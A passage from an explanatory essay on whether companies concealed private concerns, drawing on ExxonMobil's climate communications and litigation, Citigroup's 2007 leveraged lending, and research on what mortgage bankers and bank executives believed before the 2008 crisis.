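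To address the sampling objection, Supran and Oreskes (2020, *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*) searched the newspaper's archive and reviewed 1,448 advertisements. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 28 (72%) expressed doubt, somewhat less than the original 81%. Several of these came from the merged company, including one from 2000 that criticised a government climate assessment for using "unreliable models".

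Neuendorf's objection is harder to answer. Supran and Oreskes both coded a sample of 36 documents and agreed on 93% of the codes, but two people who share a view may well code documents the same way. Agreement between coders who didn't know the hypothesis would have been more convincing. Swarup did not mention that ExxonMobil had paid for Neuendorf's review.

ExxonMobil (2015) pointed out that its scientists had published more than 50 peer-reviewed papers on climate, and Supran and Oreskes accept that the company did not suppress its research. But few voters read those journals, and the company also paid to promote doubt about climate change in a national newspaper, so its silence was toward the public rather than other scientists.

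The advertorials became milder after 2004 but were still not frank. Fifteen of those that ran from 2005 onwards acknowledged human-caused warming, but 14 did so only by implication, usually by describing ways to save energy. The word "risk" appears in 13 of them. Counting these as public warnings would give the company too much credit.

### Why the companies cast doubt

Pluralistic ignorance is a poor explanation here, because oil executives had plenty of chances to find out what their peers thought. Nobody can measure what they believed about one another's views without an anonymous poll, like those researchers have run on the public's climate beliefs. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main US trade association, ran a task force on carbon dioxide and climate from 1979 to 1983. According to the minutes of a February 1980 meeting, a Stanford researcher told its members that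 warming could have "globally catastrophic effects" by the 2060s. The Global Climate Coalition, which oil, coal, car and other manufacturing companies set up in 1989 to oppose emissions limits, had its own scientific advisers. In 1995 a Mobil scientist drafted a primer for the coalition that rejected climate sceptics' arguments, but the coalition dropped that passage before distributing the text.

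The record also fits badly with a collective-action problem. A limit on emissions would have reduced demand for every oil company's products, and most of the benefit would have gone to people outside the industry. In terms of the two-firm example, the companies would have done worse by speaking together than by keeping quiet together, so they lobbied against a common rule. They argued that Kyoto was unfair because it exempted developing countries, but a company with only that complaint had no need to cast doubt on the science.

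The public record contains the evidence one would expect if oil companies had concealed what they knew about climate change for profit. In testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, Supran quoted a 1980 Exxon communications plan that described climate research as significant because "future public decisions" might "impose limits on fossil fuel combustion". A 1988 Exxon memo recommended that the company emphasise scientific uncertainty. In 1998 a group that included members from Exxon and Chevron met at the American Petroleum Institute and drafted a plan for a publicity campaign, which defined success as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science.

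The 1980s memos show what scientists and some managers thought, but a chief executive may have sincerely disagreed with them. Raymond, a chemical engineer, repeated his doubts for years, including in a 2005 television interview. However, the Los Angeles Times reported in 2015 that engineers planning a gas project off Nova Scotia for Mobil, Shell and Imperial Oil in the 1990s had allowed for a half-metre rise in sea level from global warming. This is strong evidence that the people who designed platforms believed warming was a risk, though it doesn't show what Raymond thought.

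### BP breaks ranks

On 19 May 1997 John Browne, BP's chief executive, told an audience at Stanford University that companies should consider climate policy once society takes the possibility of climate change seriously, rather than wait for conclusive proof. "We in BP have reached that point," he said. BP left the Global Climate Coalition at around the same time.

Browne later recalled the American Petroleum Institute saying that BP had "left the church". In October, at an oil congress in Beijing, Raymond questioned whether the Earth was warming at all and urged developing countries not to accept limits on fossil fuels. Shell was more receptive, and left the coalition in 1998.

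BP did change its conduct, within limits. In 1998 Browne promised to cut emissions from the company's own operations to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010, and had its business units trade emission permits with one another. BP reached the target by the end of 2001. Browne estimated that this gained the company about $650 million, largely because it stopped leaking and burning off gas that it could sell. But the target excluded the far larger emissions from customers burning BP's oil and gas, and in the same years BP became a much bigger producer by buying Amoco and Arco. In 2020 it promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40% within a decade. It weakened the promise in 2023 and dropped it in February 2025, when it raised spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year.

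Other companies then left the coalition, in what looks like a threshold cascade. DuPont left in 1997, Ford in December 1999, and DaimlerChrysler, Texaco and General Motors by March 2000. Each exit made the next less conspicuous. But the companies were also reacting to the same events, such as the Kyoto agreement and campaigns by shareholders and environmental groups, and might have left one by one even if none had noticed the others. Exxon stayed, like the people in Granovetter's model who will not join no matter how many others do.

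The departures from the coalition changed who spoke for industry more than they changed policy. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol. According to State Department notes for a meeting with the coalition that June, its members had influenced the decision. The coalition closed early in 2002, saying it had served its purpose. Leaving the coalition also did not commit carmakers to cleaner cars. Ford and General Motors still belonged to the auto industry's trade association when it sued in 2004 to block California's limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles.

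### Ten companies ask for limits

In January 2007 a group of large American companies went further and asked Congress for a law to cut national emissions by 60 to 80% by 2050, through a cap on total emissions and a market in permits. The group, the US Climate Action Partnership, began with ten companies, including BP's American arm, General Electric, DuPont and the power company Duke Energy, and four environmental organisations. ConocoPhillips and Shell joined within months. Because the members asked for legislation instead of agreeing among themselves to produce less, they avoided antitrust claims like those that climate alliances of banks and investors later faced.

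This coordinated statement fits the collective-action explanation much better than Exxon's record does. A power company that expected a carbon price eventually would rather have one that applied to its competitors too, and General Electric, which sold wind turbines, stood to gain from one. Because they signed together, none of the chief executives had to speak out alone.

But the statement did not commit anyone to support a particular bill. In June 2009 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 for a bill that drew heavily on the partnership's proposals. That summer the American Petroleum Institute organised rallies against it, although BP, ConocoPhillips and Shell belonged to both groups. In February 2010, with the bill stuck in the Senate, BP, ConocoPhillips and the machinery maker Caterpillar left the partnership. ConocoPhillips complained that the legislation treated refiners unfairly.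 The Senate's leaders gave up on the bill in July. The companies may have wanted a law in 2007 but disliked the one on offer. Either way, the call for a law had required little of them, and several left the partnership when an actual bill would have imposed costs.

### A lobbyist on the carbon tax

ExxonMobil took up a carbon tax in January 2009, when Tillerson announced that he preferred one to the emission permits Congress was turning to. In 2017 the company became a founding member of the Climate Leadership Council, which campaigned for a carbon tax, and in 2018 it pledged $1 million over two years to a related lobbying group. It spent more than $10 million on federal lobbying in 2018 alone.

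In 2021 undercover reporters from Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's investigative unit, posed as recruitment consultants and recorded a video call with Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington. McCoy said that nobody was going to propose a tax on all Americans and that supporting one "gives us a talking point". He also admitted that the company had fought some of the science and joined "shadow groups" against early climate efforts, and said it had been looking after its investments and shareholders.

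Darren Woods, the chief executive, said that McCoy's remarks did not represent the company's position, and McCoy apologised. The council suspended ExxonMobil in August. McCoy thought he was talking to a recruiter and may have been trying to sound shrewd, so his account of the company's motives is not conclusive. A company can also sincerely prefer a tax it doesn't expect to be enacted. ExxonMobil's actions are more useful evidence than McCoy's opinion of them. After twelve years of supporting a tax, the company had not put serious money behind any bill to impose one, so its support was cheap talk in the game-theory sense. If McCoy was right, it was also preference falsification, because the company claimed more concern than it had.

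### The papers come out

The general public learned of Exxon's early concern from journalists. In September 2015 reporters at Inside Climate News began to publish Exxon's memos from the 1970s and 1980s, and journalists from Columbia University and the Los Angeles Times followed in October. Former employees and collaborators talked to them, which fits the idea that fear of an employer had kept some people quiet. Hoffert, who had helped write the best-scoring forecast, told a congressional committee in 2019 that Exxon had publicly promoted views that its own scientists knew were wrong.

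ExxonMobil called the stories misleading, though it accepted in 2015 that its "past participation in broad coalitions" against climate policies would draw criticism. The company's *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) describes the whole affair as a coordinated campaign by activists and their funders. There was some coordination. The Rockefeller Family Fund paid for the Columbia reporting, and its officers wrote in The New York Review of Books that they had hoped to build support for strong climate policies. Their motives don't change what the memos contain, but they may have affected which memos the public heard about.

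New York's attorney general then sued ExxonMobil, accusing it of misleading investors about how it accounted for future climate rules, and lost at trial in December 2019. The judge stressed that he was ruling on securities law and not on the company's responsibility for climate change. Massachusetts sued the company for allegedly deceiving consumers as well as investors, and that case is still producing evidence. Kusnetz (2026), in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*, reported in October that the state's latest court filings included previously undisclosed documents about the company's internal deliberations.

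Yoder (2026), in *As climate lawsuits advance, the oil industry enters 'panic mode'*, counted scores of cases moving slowly towards trial, including one over a death. On 2 November 2026 an Oregon judge rejected all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss a suit in which Multnomah County (2026) seeks more than $51 billion from Exxon and others. The larger uncertainty is how the Supreme Court will rule. On 5 October it heard an attempt by ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, to end a suit by the city and county of Boulder, Colorado. Law360's *Oil Cos. Insist High Court Must End Colo. Climate Suit* reports the companies' argument that the case would let juries make energy policy. Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, reports that the ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead. After the hearing,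 Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, thought the outcome was open.

Publication changed what ExxonMobil could plausibly say, but its business kept growing. The company has promised to bring emissions from its own operations to net zero by 2050, but like BP's 1998 promise, this leaves out emissions from the fuel its customers burn. In 2024 it bought Pioneer, a large Texas oil producer, for about $60 billion. Damages on the scale that Multnomah County wants would make oil companies pay for past deception, which no speech or joint statement has done.

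The suits may also make other companies less willing to study their risks or keep records. Plaintiffs could quote Exxon's scientists because Exxon had paid for good research and kept the memos, so a cautious lawyer elsewhere might advise a client to do less of both. In September 2026 Republicans in Congress introduced bills to shield fossil fuel companies from climate lawsuits. A general shield would protect companies that had kept quiet as well as those that had spoken, whereas a safe harbour would protect a company in return for speaking.

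## Citigroup's chief executive and the lending boom of 2007

In July 2007 Charles Prince, chief executive of Citigroup, then one of the world's largest banks, told a reporter that his bank was "still dancing", and the remark became a byword for reckless lending. Three years later he told a commission that Congress had set up to investigate the financial crisis that he had been worried about the loans he was referring to. He said no bank could stop making them alone, so he had suggested that regulators restrain all the banks at once. Oil companies, by contrast, lobbied for years against a common limit on their business. If Prince's account is right, the banks had a collective-action problem that more candour among their leaders would not have solved.

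### Loans on the borrower's terms

A leveraged loan is a loan to a company that already has a lot of debt or a weak credit rating. Many such loans pay for buyouts, in which a private equity firm buys a company mostly with borrowed money that the company must then repay. In a $10 billion buyout, the firm might put in $3 billion and borrow $7 billion. The firm keeps most of the gain if the company does well, but the lenders can lose heavily if the company fails.

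Banks planned to pass most of this debt on to others. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *All In*, a chapter of its final report, describes how a bank would arrange a package of loans to one company, share the short-term credit lines with other banks and sell the longer-term loans to investors. Many of the longer-term loans went into collateralised loan obligations, or CLOs, which pool loans and sell investors slices of the pool, with some slices repaid before others. A bank that expects to sell a loan has less reason to refuse a weak one. But if it promises $7 billion and the buyers disappear before it can sell the loans, it must lend the money itself.

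*Private equity and leveraged finance markets*, a report from the CGFS, a committee of central banks, describes considerable growth in leveraged finance from early in the decade. As the market grew, borrowing became cheaper and the terms looser. Ordinary corporate loans have covenants, conditions that limit the company's other debts and require it to keep some cash, so that lenders can step in before it misses a payment. "Covenant-lite" loans left these conditions out. "Payment-in-kind" loans let the borrower pay interest by taking on more debt. A company that borrowed $1 billion this way at 10% a year and paid nothing for three years would owe about $1.33 billion.

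In April 2007 the private equity firm KKR announced that it would buy First Data, a payments processor, with loans from banks including Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch. In July its rival Blackstone announced that it would buy the Hilton hotel chain with $20 billion of financing, also from large banks. Some buyouts of the period ended badly for the lenders. Energy Future Holdings, a power company that KKR and two partners bought in 2007, later defaulted on $35.8 billion, a record for a buyout, according to *Private Equity at Work*, an article from the American think tank CEPR.

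### "Still dancing"

Prince made his remark to the Financial Times during a visit to Japan. He said that when the music stopped, in terms of liquidity, things would be complicated, but that while it was playing "you've got to get up and dance". By liquidity he meant the supply of investors' money that let banks pass their loans on.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), a transcript from 17 March of that year, gives the fullest account of what he had in mind. Prince had his lawyers with him, and the interviewer began by reminding him that he was legally obliged to tell the truth. Prince thanked the interviewer for quoting the whole remark, because the newspaper usually left out the part about the music stopping. He said he had been talking only about loans to private equity firms, which had pushed the banks into terms "quite unfavorable" for the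 lender. He doubted that the loans, though legal, were smart.

Prince also thought that no major bank could stop making these loans. At the commission's public hearing that April, he said that Citigroup could have lost market share and key employees. He could not have told his bankers that the company was sitting out the boom and expected "to have any people left". Bill Thomas, the commission's vice-chairman, compared him to a lemming that would not be the one to stop walking. Prince had also told the interviewer that outside analysts forecast a bank's earnings every quarter and that investors held the bank to the forecast. A bank that gave up a profitable business would probably have missed its forecast long before anyone knew whether the decision had been prudent.

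Prince said in July that the money would dry up and that this would cause trouble. Anyone who knew the market could have heard a warning, but almost everyone heard a boast. He told the interviewer that he had phrased it either "unartfully" or "too artfully". He may have thought he was being clearer than he was, as in Miller's illusion of transparency. But two weeks earlier he had made the point much more directly to people who could do something about it.

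### The dinner at the New York Fed

On 26 June 2007 the heads of the large Wall Street firms had dinner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised Citigroup's parent company. Timothy Geithner, the bank's president, hosted, and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson attended. In his memoir, part of which the interviewer read aloud to Prince, Paulson wrote that Prince had asked whether, given the competition, regulators should restrain some of the riskier practices. Paulson summed up the question as whether officials could "order us not to take all these risks".

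Prince confirmed that he had asked this, though he wasn't sure of the date. In the commission's transcript he says that almost all the heads of the banks and securities firms were there and that they discussed how competition had worsened the terms of private equity loans. He told the group that no firm could back away alone and that the firms could not agree among themselves to do so. The regulators recognised the problem too, he said, so they "ought to consider directing us to tighten up".

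Not everyone believed that Prince had made the request. Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent* (2010), a finance blog post from the day of the hearing, called for evidence. Paulson's memoir, already in print by then, is good evidence of the request. Paulson wrote it before Prince testified, and he had no obvious reason to invent a request that he and other officials had not acted on.

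Paulson may have remembered the question as sharper than it was, since he was writing after Prince's remark had become notorious and told the two stories together. The two men also describe its scope differently. Paulson recalled Prince asking about risky practices in general, while Prince said he had asked only about loans to private equity firms. The narrower version suited Prince, who was trying to explain why he had not worried more about mortgages. Either way, he asked the question over dinner and did not make a formal proposal. He had other chances to press it, as ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, quoted him telling the hearing that he met regulators at least once a quarter, sometimes privately.

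### Why the regulators did not act

The interviewer did not ask how Geithner or Paulson had replied. No new limit on leveraged lending followed before the CLO market froze later that summer. Banks then had to keep loans they had promised to make and expected to sell. A limit would have had to take effect within weeks to make much difference, and even then it would have prevented only new commitments.

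Supervisors were also reluctant to give banks such orders. According to the commission's report, they relied heavily on banks' own risk management systems. The New York Fed concluded in a review after the crisis that a belief in self-correcting markets had kept supervisors from imposing their own views. Other Federal Reserve banks found that the New York Fed had not supervised Citigroup adequately, in a study that the commission disclosed the day before Prince testified. Prince defended the regulators at the hearing, saying they had made the same mistake as the bank.

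The regulators' handling of mortgages shows how Prince's request might have fared if they had taken it up. When the agencies drafted guidance on riskier kinds of home loan, the American Bankers Association complained that it overstated the danger, and one of the agencies helped to delay it for almost a year. Susan Bies, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, recalled a worry that tighter standards for banks would favour mortgage lenders that the Fed did not regulate. Some lenders could also choose a more lenient supervisor, as Countrywide, the largest mortgage lender, did during the boom. The banks' trade association had therefore resisted restraint on one kind of lending shortly before Prince asked for it on another. He may have wanted a rule more than his industry did, or he may have found it easier to support a rule because nobody had written it yet.

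### The loans he wasn't worried about

Prince insisted that neither his remark nor his request concerned mortgages, and Citigroup's largest losses came from mortgage securities. In October 2007 the bank told the public that it had $13 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with poor credit, while its board saw a figure of $55 billion. In written questions to the bank's former leaders, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) noted that the larger figure included about $16 billion of "super-senior" securities, the slices of mortgage pools that were supposed to be the last to lose money. About $27 billion more came from promises that could require the bank to buy or fund similar securities. Citigroup's North American business lost about $29 billion in 2008, and the company needed three bailouts.

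ABC News (2010) reported that Prince and Robert Rubin, a senior adviser at the bank and former Treasury Secretary, said at the hearing that they had learned of the huge mortgage holdings only in September 2007. They said that even then they had trusted the securities' triple-A ratings. Prince told the interviewer that colleagues had assured him house prices would have to fall 30% nationwide before Citigroup had a problem. Researchers have studied whether the people who packaged mortgages knew better by examining those people's own home purchases.

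Citigroup's internal papers partly support Prince's later claim that buyout loans were his main concern that summer. On 15 August 2007 he wrote to the directors that conditions in the credit markets were probably worse than anything they had read. He named two problems, leveraged lending and subprime mortgages, and said that the bank's exposure to subprime was more limited. But he wrote the letter seven weeks after the dinner, when the trouble was already in the newspapers, so it is weak evidence of how worried he had been in June. In mid-July Citigroup had reported the best six months in its 200-year history, and Prince recalled that he and his colleagues "felt very good" about the company. He seems to have thought of the buyout loans as bad business that might cost the bank money, but not as a threat to its survival.

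### Did the bank heads have a collective-action problem?

By Prince's account, the bank heads had discussed the bad terms in the same room, so each knew that others were uneasy and that everyone there had heard this. An anonymous poll would have told them little that was new, and in the collective-action version of the two-firm example it would not have changed what they did.

The banks also could not have fixed the problem with a private agreement, which left only a rule imposed from outside. Prince, who had been Citigroup's general counsel before he ran it, told the interviewer that if he had called the other chief executives to propose tougher terms, lawyers would have warned him that he could go to jail.

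Prince is the main source for what the other bank heads thought that evening, and he had an interest in showing that everyone was trapped. The claim that no bank could stop explains why Citigroup stayed in leveraged lending, but not why it was still expanding that lending as late as July 2007, as the commission found. Prince treated the choice as all or nothing, but a worried bank could probably have taken smaller shares of each deal or turned down the worst ones, losing some fees without losing all its bankers.

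Even the blogger who doubted the request accepted Prince's account of the incentives. Naked Capitalism compared Citigroup with British mortgage lenders. When one began lending several times a borrower's income, the cautious ones lost business and had to follow or explain themselves to shareholders. But the blogger rejected Prince's remedy because he thought regulators should never dictate which risks a bank could take. He wanted the Federal Reserve to make risk less rewarding or, failing that, Congress to break up the riskiest institutions.

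### What happened when regulators did step in

Six years after the dinner, American regulators did roughly what Prince said he had asked for. In March 2013 the three main federal bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued joint guidance on the standards banks should apply when making leveraged loans and how they should rate the risks. *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2016) lists the agencies' reasons. Leveraged lending was growing fast, unregulated investors were taking a larger part in it, and lending standards were slipping, much as they had in the mortgage market before the crisis.

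Kim, Plosser and Santos all worked at the New York Fed, which helped to enforce the guidance they studied. Their paper, *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (2018), found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after supervisors had issued important clarifications. The effect was then substantial. Business Insider's *Wall Street regulators just got a powerful reminder* quotes an earlier version of the research, which found that the banks cut their leveraged lending to below its level before the guidance.

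Investment funds and other non-bank lenders increased their leveraged lending when the large banks withdrew, as bankers who arranged such debt had predicted at the time of the guidance. Kim and colleagues did not find that these lenders had laxer policies than the banks, but they found that the non-banks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new loans. If so, a bank that had stopped lending to a heavily indebted company might now be lending to a fund that lent to that company. According to Kramer Levin's *The Federal Reserve Bank of New York finds that the leveraged lending*, a law firm's note on the earlier version, the researchers concluded that the regulated banks had cut their leveraged lending without shedding a similar amount of risk.

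These results don't quite isolate the effect of the guidance, because annual stress tests and higher capital requirements also gave the largest banks reasons to cut risky lending in those years. But the banks responded only after the clarifications, which suggests that the guidance mattered.

Buyout loans did become safer in some respects. Fahlenbrach (2024) compared buyout lending before and after the crisis and found that private equity firms now put in about 40% more of their own money, which leaves lenders a larger cushion. More lenders share each loan, and each has less at stake. Leveraged lending rules explain only part of the change, and shifts in the loan market also contributed.

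A similar rule in 2007 would have run into the same problem sooner. Goldman Sachs, Lehman and Merrill Lynch, which all lent to First Data's buyers, answered mainly to the Securities and Exchange Commission, not the Federal Reserve, and investors outside the banks were already buying most of the long-term loans. An order from the Fed alone would have left Citigroup's bankers with plenty of other places to work. After 2013 the largest banks lost business to competitors outside the rule, as Prince had feared Citigroup would if it stopped alone, but because they all lost business, none of them fell behind the others.

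## What mortgage bankers believed before 2008

Before 2008, mortgage bankers may have believed the reassuring things they said, and so had no private concern to hide. Charles Prince said that Citigroup's mortgage securities had not worried him. Many people find this hard to believe of anyone in the business, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission wrote that alarm bells had been "clanging inside financial institutions" for years. If the Commission was right, mortgage bankers were worried and hid it.

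Interviews after the crash can't settle what mortgage bankers believed before it, because a banker who says he saw it coming admits to deceiving his customers, and one who says he didn't admits to incompetence. Economists have therefore studied what bankers did with their own money. A trader may sell mortgage securities he distrusts because his employer pays him to, but he has no such incentive to buy himself a house he thinks is overpriced.

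Bankers' home purchases can show that they did not expect a crash, but not that they never worried about one. Suppose a banker thinks a house will gain 5% over the next few years if the market holds and lose 30% if it crashes. Ignoring the value of living there, he gains on average by buying if 5(1 − p) > 30p, where p is the probability he gives to a crash, so p must be below 1/7, or about 14%. A banker who buys therefore probably doesn't expect a crash, but he would still buy if he put the chance at 10%, and a 10% chance of a national housing crash is a serious private concern.

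### The homes of mortgage managers

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) studied people who worked in securitisation, the business of pooling loans and selling securities backed by them. They chose 400 mid-level managers from the registration list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, and traced them through public property records. Most were vice-presidents or managing directors at banks, mortgage lenders and investment firms. They were compared with 400 stock analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders, and with 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. The analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, so Wall Street pay is less likely to explain a difference between them and the managers.

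Managers who saw the crash coming might have sold homes between 2004 and 2006. Since moving is costly and the date of a crash is hard to guess, they might instead have avoided buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one.

| | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second homes and dearer homes bought per 100 homeowners, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| The same, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
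| The same, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Homes sold and not replaced per 100 homeowners, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| The same, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Effect of buying and selling on total return, 2000–2010 (percentage points) | −3.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The managers did neither. In 2005, near the top of the market, they bought about seven more second homes or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners than the analysts did, after the researchers adjusted for age and for whether people already owned several homes. They also bought more than the lawyers, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California, where prices rose and fell much more than in New York.

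The managers' purchases show little sign that they feared a crash but bought anyway because they could pass the loss to their lenders. They typically borrowed about 80% of the price, as the other groups did, and did not favour states where lenders can't pursue a borrower's other assets. They also did not become noticeably more cautious about the price of a home relative to their income, as people who expected their bonuses to disappear might have done.

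The last row of the table compares each group's results with what its members would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. Among the managers, the 161 who worked for firms that issued mortgage securities did about six points worse on this measure than the 239 who worked for firms that bought them. Managers at the companies whose shares later fell furthest, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide, did worse than those at companies that fared better. If the sellers had known a crash was coming, one would expect the opposite.

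The managers might still have known that subprime loans were bad but thought their own suburbs safe, because few of them lived where those loans were common. Cheng and colleagues also could not see whether the managers had bet against housing in other ways, though this was difficult for an individual to do. People who attend an industry's conference may also be more enthusiastic about the industry than colleagues who don't.

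### Bank chiefs and their shares

The chief executives mostly had more to lose than their managers. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, followed the heads of 95 American banks and lenders. At the end of 2006 the median chief held shares and options in his own bank worth about eight times his annual pay, and he could already have cashed in many of the options. More than three-quarters of the chiefs reported selling no shares over the next two years. The chiefs lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, about half of what those shares had been worth, and the median loss was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz searched the chiefs' filings for contracts protecting them against a fall in the share price and found none.

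Banks did worse in the crisis when their chief executives had more to gain from a rise in the share price. For each standard deviation increase in that potential gain, the bank's shares did 9.6 percentage points worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think these executives took risks they believed would pay off for shareholders and themselves.

A chief executive might keep his shares for other reasons. A large sale would alarm investors and might bring a prosecution for insider trading. Some chief executives had also already taken out so much money that they could afford to gamble with the rest. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the heads of Bear Stearns and Lehman took home about $289 million and $461 million between 2000 and 2008. Bhagat and Bolton (2011), in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, argue that this kind of pay led executives to take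 excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. But executives could have taken those risks without expecting a collapse, and few would have kept so many shares if they had expected one.

*Anticipating the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Adebambo, Brockman and Yan, 2015) compared how executives and directors (insiders) of financial companies and of other companies traded their own companies' shares. In each half-year from 2006 to 2008, insiders at financial companies bought more shares, or sold fewer, than insiders elsewhere, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the six periods. From the second half of 2007, insiders at financial companies bought more than they sold, although the crisis had begun.

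Outsiders were somewhat warier. Analysts rated financial companies below others in every month of the three years, and large investors held less of their stock. The analysts may simply have liked bank shares less rather than foreseen the crisis, since the gap in ratings was wider in January 2006 than in June 2007, on the eve of the crisis.

### Executives who sold early

An industry-wide average could hide a minority who knew better. Peydró, Akin and Marin (2016), in *Anticipating the Financial Crisis*, looked for them at 170 banks. They measured how much each bank's top five executives increased their share sales between January 2005 and March 2006, just before national house prices peaked. An increase one standard deviation larger went with performance 7.3 points worse in the crisis, or 13.3 points worse among banks with above-average exposure to property. Sales by outside directors and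 more junior officers did not predict performance, which suggests that the top executives were using knowledge that the others lacked.

Peydró and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who looked at sales in 2007 and 2008. An executive who foresees a crash has reason to sell long before it, because selling just ahead of bad news invites prosecution. Peydró and colleagues also found that banks whose executives had sold more did not later cut their property lending, borrowing or dividends more than other banks did, so if those executives were worried, they acted on it only in their personal trading.

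But the sales were modest. At the median bank, the top five executives together sold 0.12% of the company over the 15 months, worth about half a million dollars at a bank of median size. Executives also sell shares to pay for houses and school fees, and an executive can think his bank's shares have become expensive without expecting a financial crisis.

Cziraki (2018), in *Trading by bank insiders before and during the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, dates the selling later. From mid-2006, when house prices first fell, insiders at banks with a large exposure to housing became 20% more likely to sell than insiders at other banks. Before 2006 the two groups traded alike. In an early draft, *Trading by Bank Insiders before and during the Financial Crisis* (Cziraki, 2011), the pattern was strongest among chief executives. They usually sold about 4% of their holdings a year, but in 2006 those whose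 banks later did worst sold about nine percentage points more of their holdings than those whose banks did best.

If the executives began selling after prices turned, they were reacting to public news, though they understood better than outsiders how badly it would hurt their own banks. If they began selling more in 2005, some were worried while the public was still buying. Peydró and colleagues attribute the disagreement over dates to differences in method, in the insiders studied and in the sample, which had about twice as many banks in their study. Both results imply only that executives at the more exposed banks sold more than the rest, not that most executives sold heavily.

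### Angelo Mozilo's two opinions

Angelo Mozilo, who co-founded Countrywide and ran it until 2008, had the fourth-largest holding in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample, worth $320.9 million at the end of 2006. That suggests he believed in the company, but according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, he also exercised 5.1 million share options between November 2006 and August 2007 and sold the shares for more than $139 million.

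Tests of insider trading can easily miss sales like these. Fahlenbrach and Stulz left out shares that executives sold as soon as they had exercised their options, and Adebambo and colleagues left out all trades connected with options. These exclusions are reasonable because executives often cash in options routinely, but they mean that an executive could take out a large sum without being counted as a seller.

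In June 2009 the SEC sued Angelo Mozilo, Countrywide's former chief executive, and two colleagues for misleading investors. Its complaint quoted his emails. In April 2006 he had written to Countrywide's president about loans that gave subprime borrowers the whole price of a house, saying that in all his years in the business he had "never seen a more toxic" product. That September he wrote that the company was "flying blind" on how its pay-option mortgages would perform if unemployment rose and house prices fell. These mortgages let borrowers pay less than the interest due and add the rest to their debt. Less than four months earlier, he had assured an investor conference that their performance was well understood because the product had a 20-year history.

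Mozilo publicly expressed less uncertainty than he felt, whereas Exxon's chief executives had expressed more than their scientists reported. His emails from the time show that he was privately concerned about products he was praising in public. They don't show that he expected a national crash, because he didn't know what was ahead.

Countrywide kept such doubts within a small circle. The SEC alleged that the chief risk officer, John McMurray, had pressed colleagues to tell investors more about the company's loosening standards, and that they had refused. It also alleged that Countrywide had a policy of matching whatever terms its competitors offered, so the lender with the loosest standards could set Countrywide's. Prince described a similar bind in buyout lending. Unlike Prince, Mozilo did not ask regulators to restrain everyone.

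Mozilo denied wrongdoing. His side argued that Countrywide had disclosed what kind of loans it made and that he had sold his shares under plans fixed in advance. In October 2010, days before the trial, he settled without admitting the allegations. He agreed to pay $67.5 million and never again to serve as an officer or director of a public company. Because he settled, no court ruled on what he had believed. Without the lawsuit, investors might never have seen the emails.

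### Richard Bowen's warning

At Citigroup, the warning came from lower in the hierarchy. Richard Bowen, a chief underwriter in the consumer lending business, was responsible for checking mortgages that the bank bought from other lenders. In mid-2006 he found that about 60% of the loans in one large category did not meet the bank's standards, often because documents were missing. By his account, the figure rose above 80% during 2007. He reported the problem to his superiors in emails and committee meetings, but the bank kept buying mortgages.

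On 3 November 2007 Bowen wrote to Robert Rubin, the senior adviser, and to Citigroup's finance, risk and audit chiefs. He warned of large possible losses and asked for an outside investigation. Prince resigned the next day over the bank's mortgage losses. Rubin later recalled that somebody had passed the message to the right people and that they had acted promptly. Citigroup said it had investigated and changed its reviews. Bowen told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had gone from supervising 220 people to two.

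Few people outside the bank knew of the warning until Bowen testified in April 2010, the day before Prince and Rubin. He had raised his concerns repeatedly, but with people who could decide to take them no further. A law protecting employees who go to a regulator would have helped him only if he had been willing to go outside the bank.

Bowen knew that many loans broke the bank's rules, but he did not claim to have predicted a fall in house prices, and defective loans cause far fewer losses while prices are rising. His evidence also does not prove that the people at the top shared his concern before November 2007. As in Malenko's model of directors, each person may have known one fact that would have meant much more when combined with what the others knew. An underwriter could see the bad files and a trader could see the bank's positions, but neither may have seen the full risk.

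### Did everyone know?

In hindsight, this scattered knowledge looks like a shared secret. After the crash, lawyers and investigators searched the files for alarmed emails and quoted them, but nobody published the emails in which bankers told each other that the loans looked fine. Suppose 10,000 people worked on mortgage securities and 2% of them wrote something damning. A lawyer with access to all their files would have 200 people to quote, even though the other 9,800 had written nothing damning. The files are also an imperfect guide to what people believed, because some who were worried will have avoided writing anything down.

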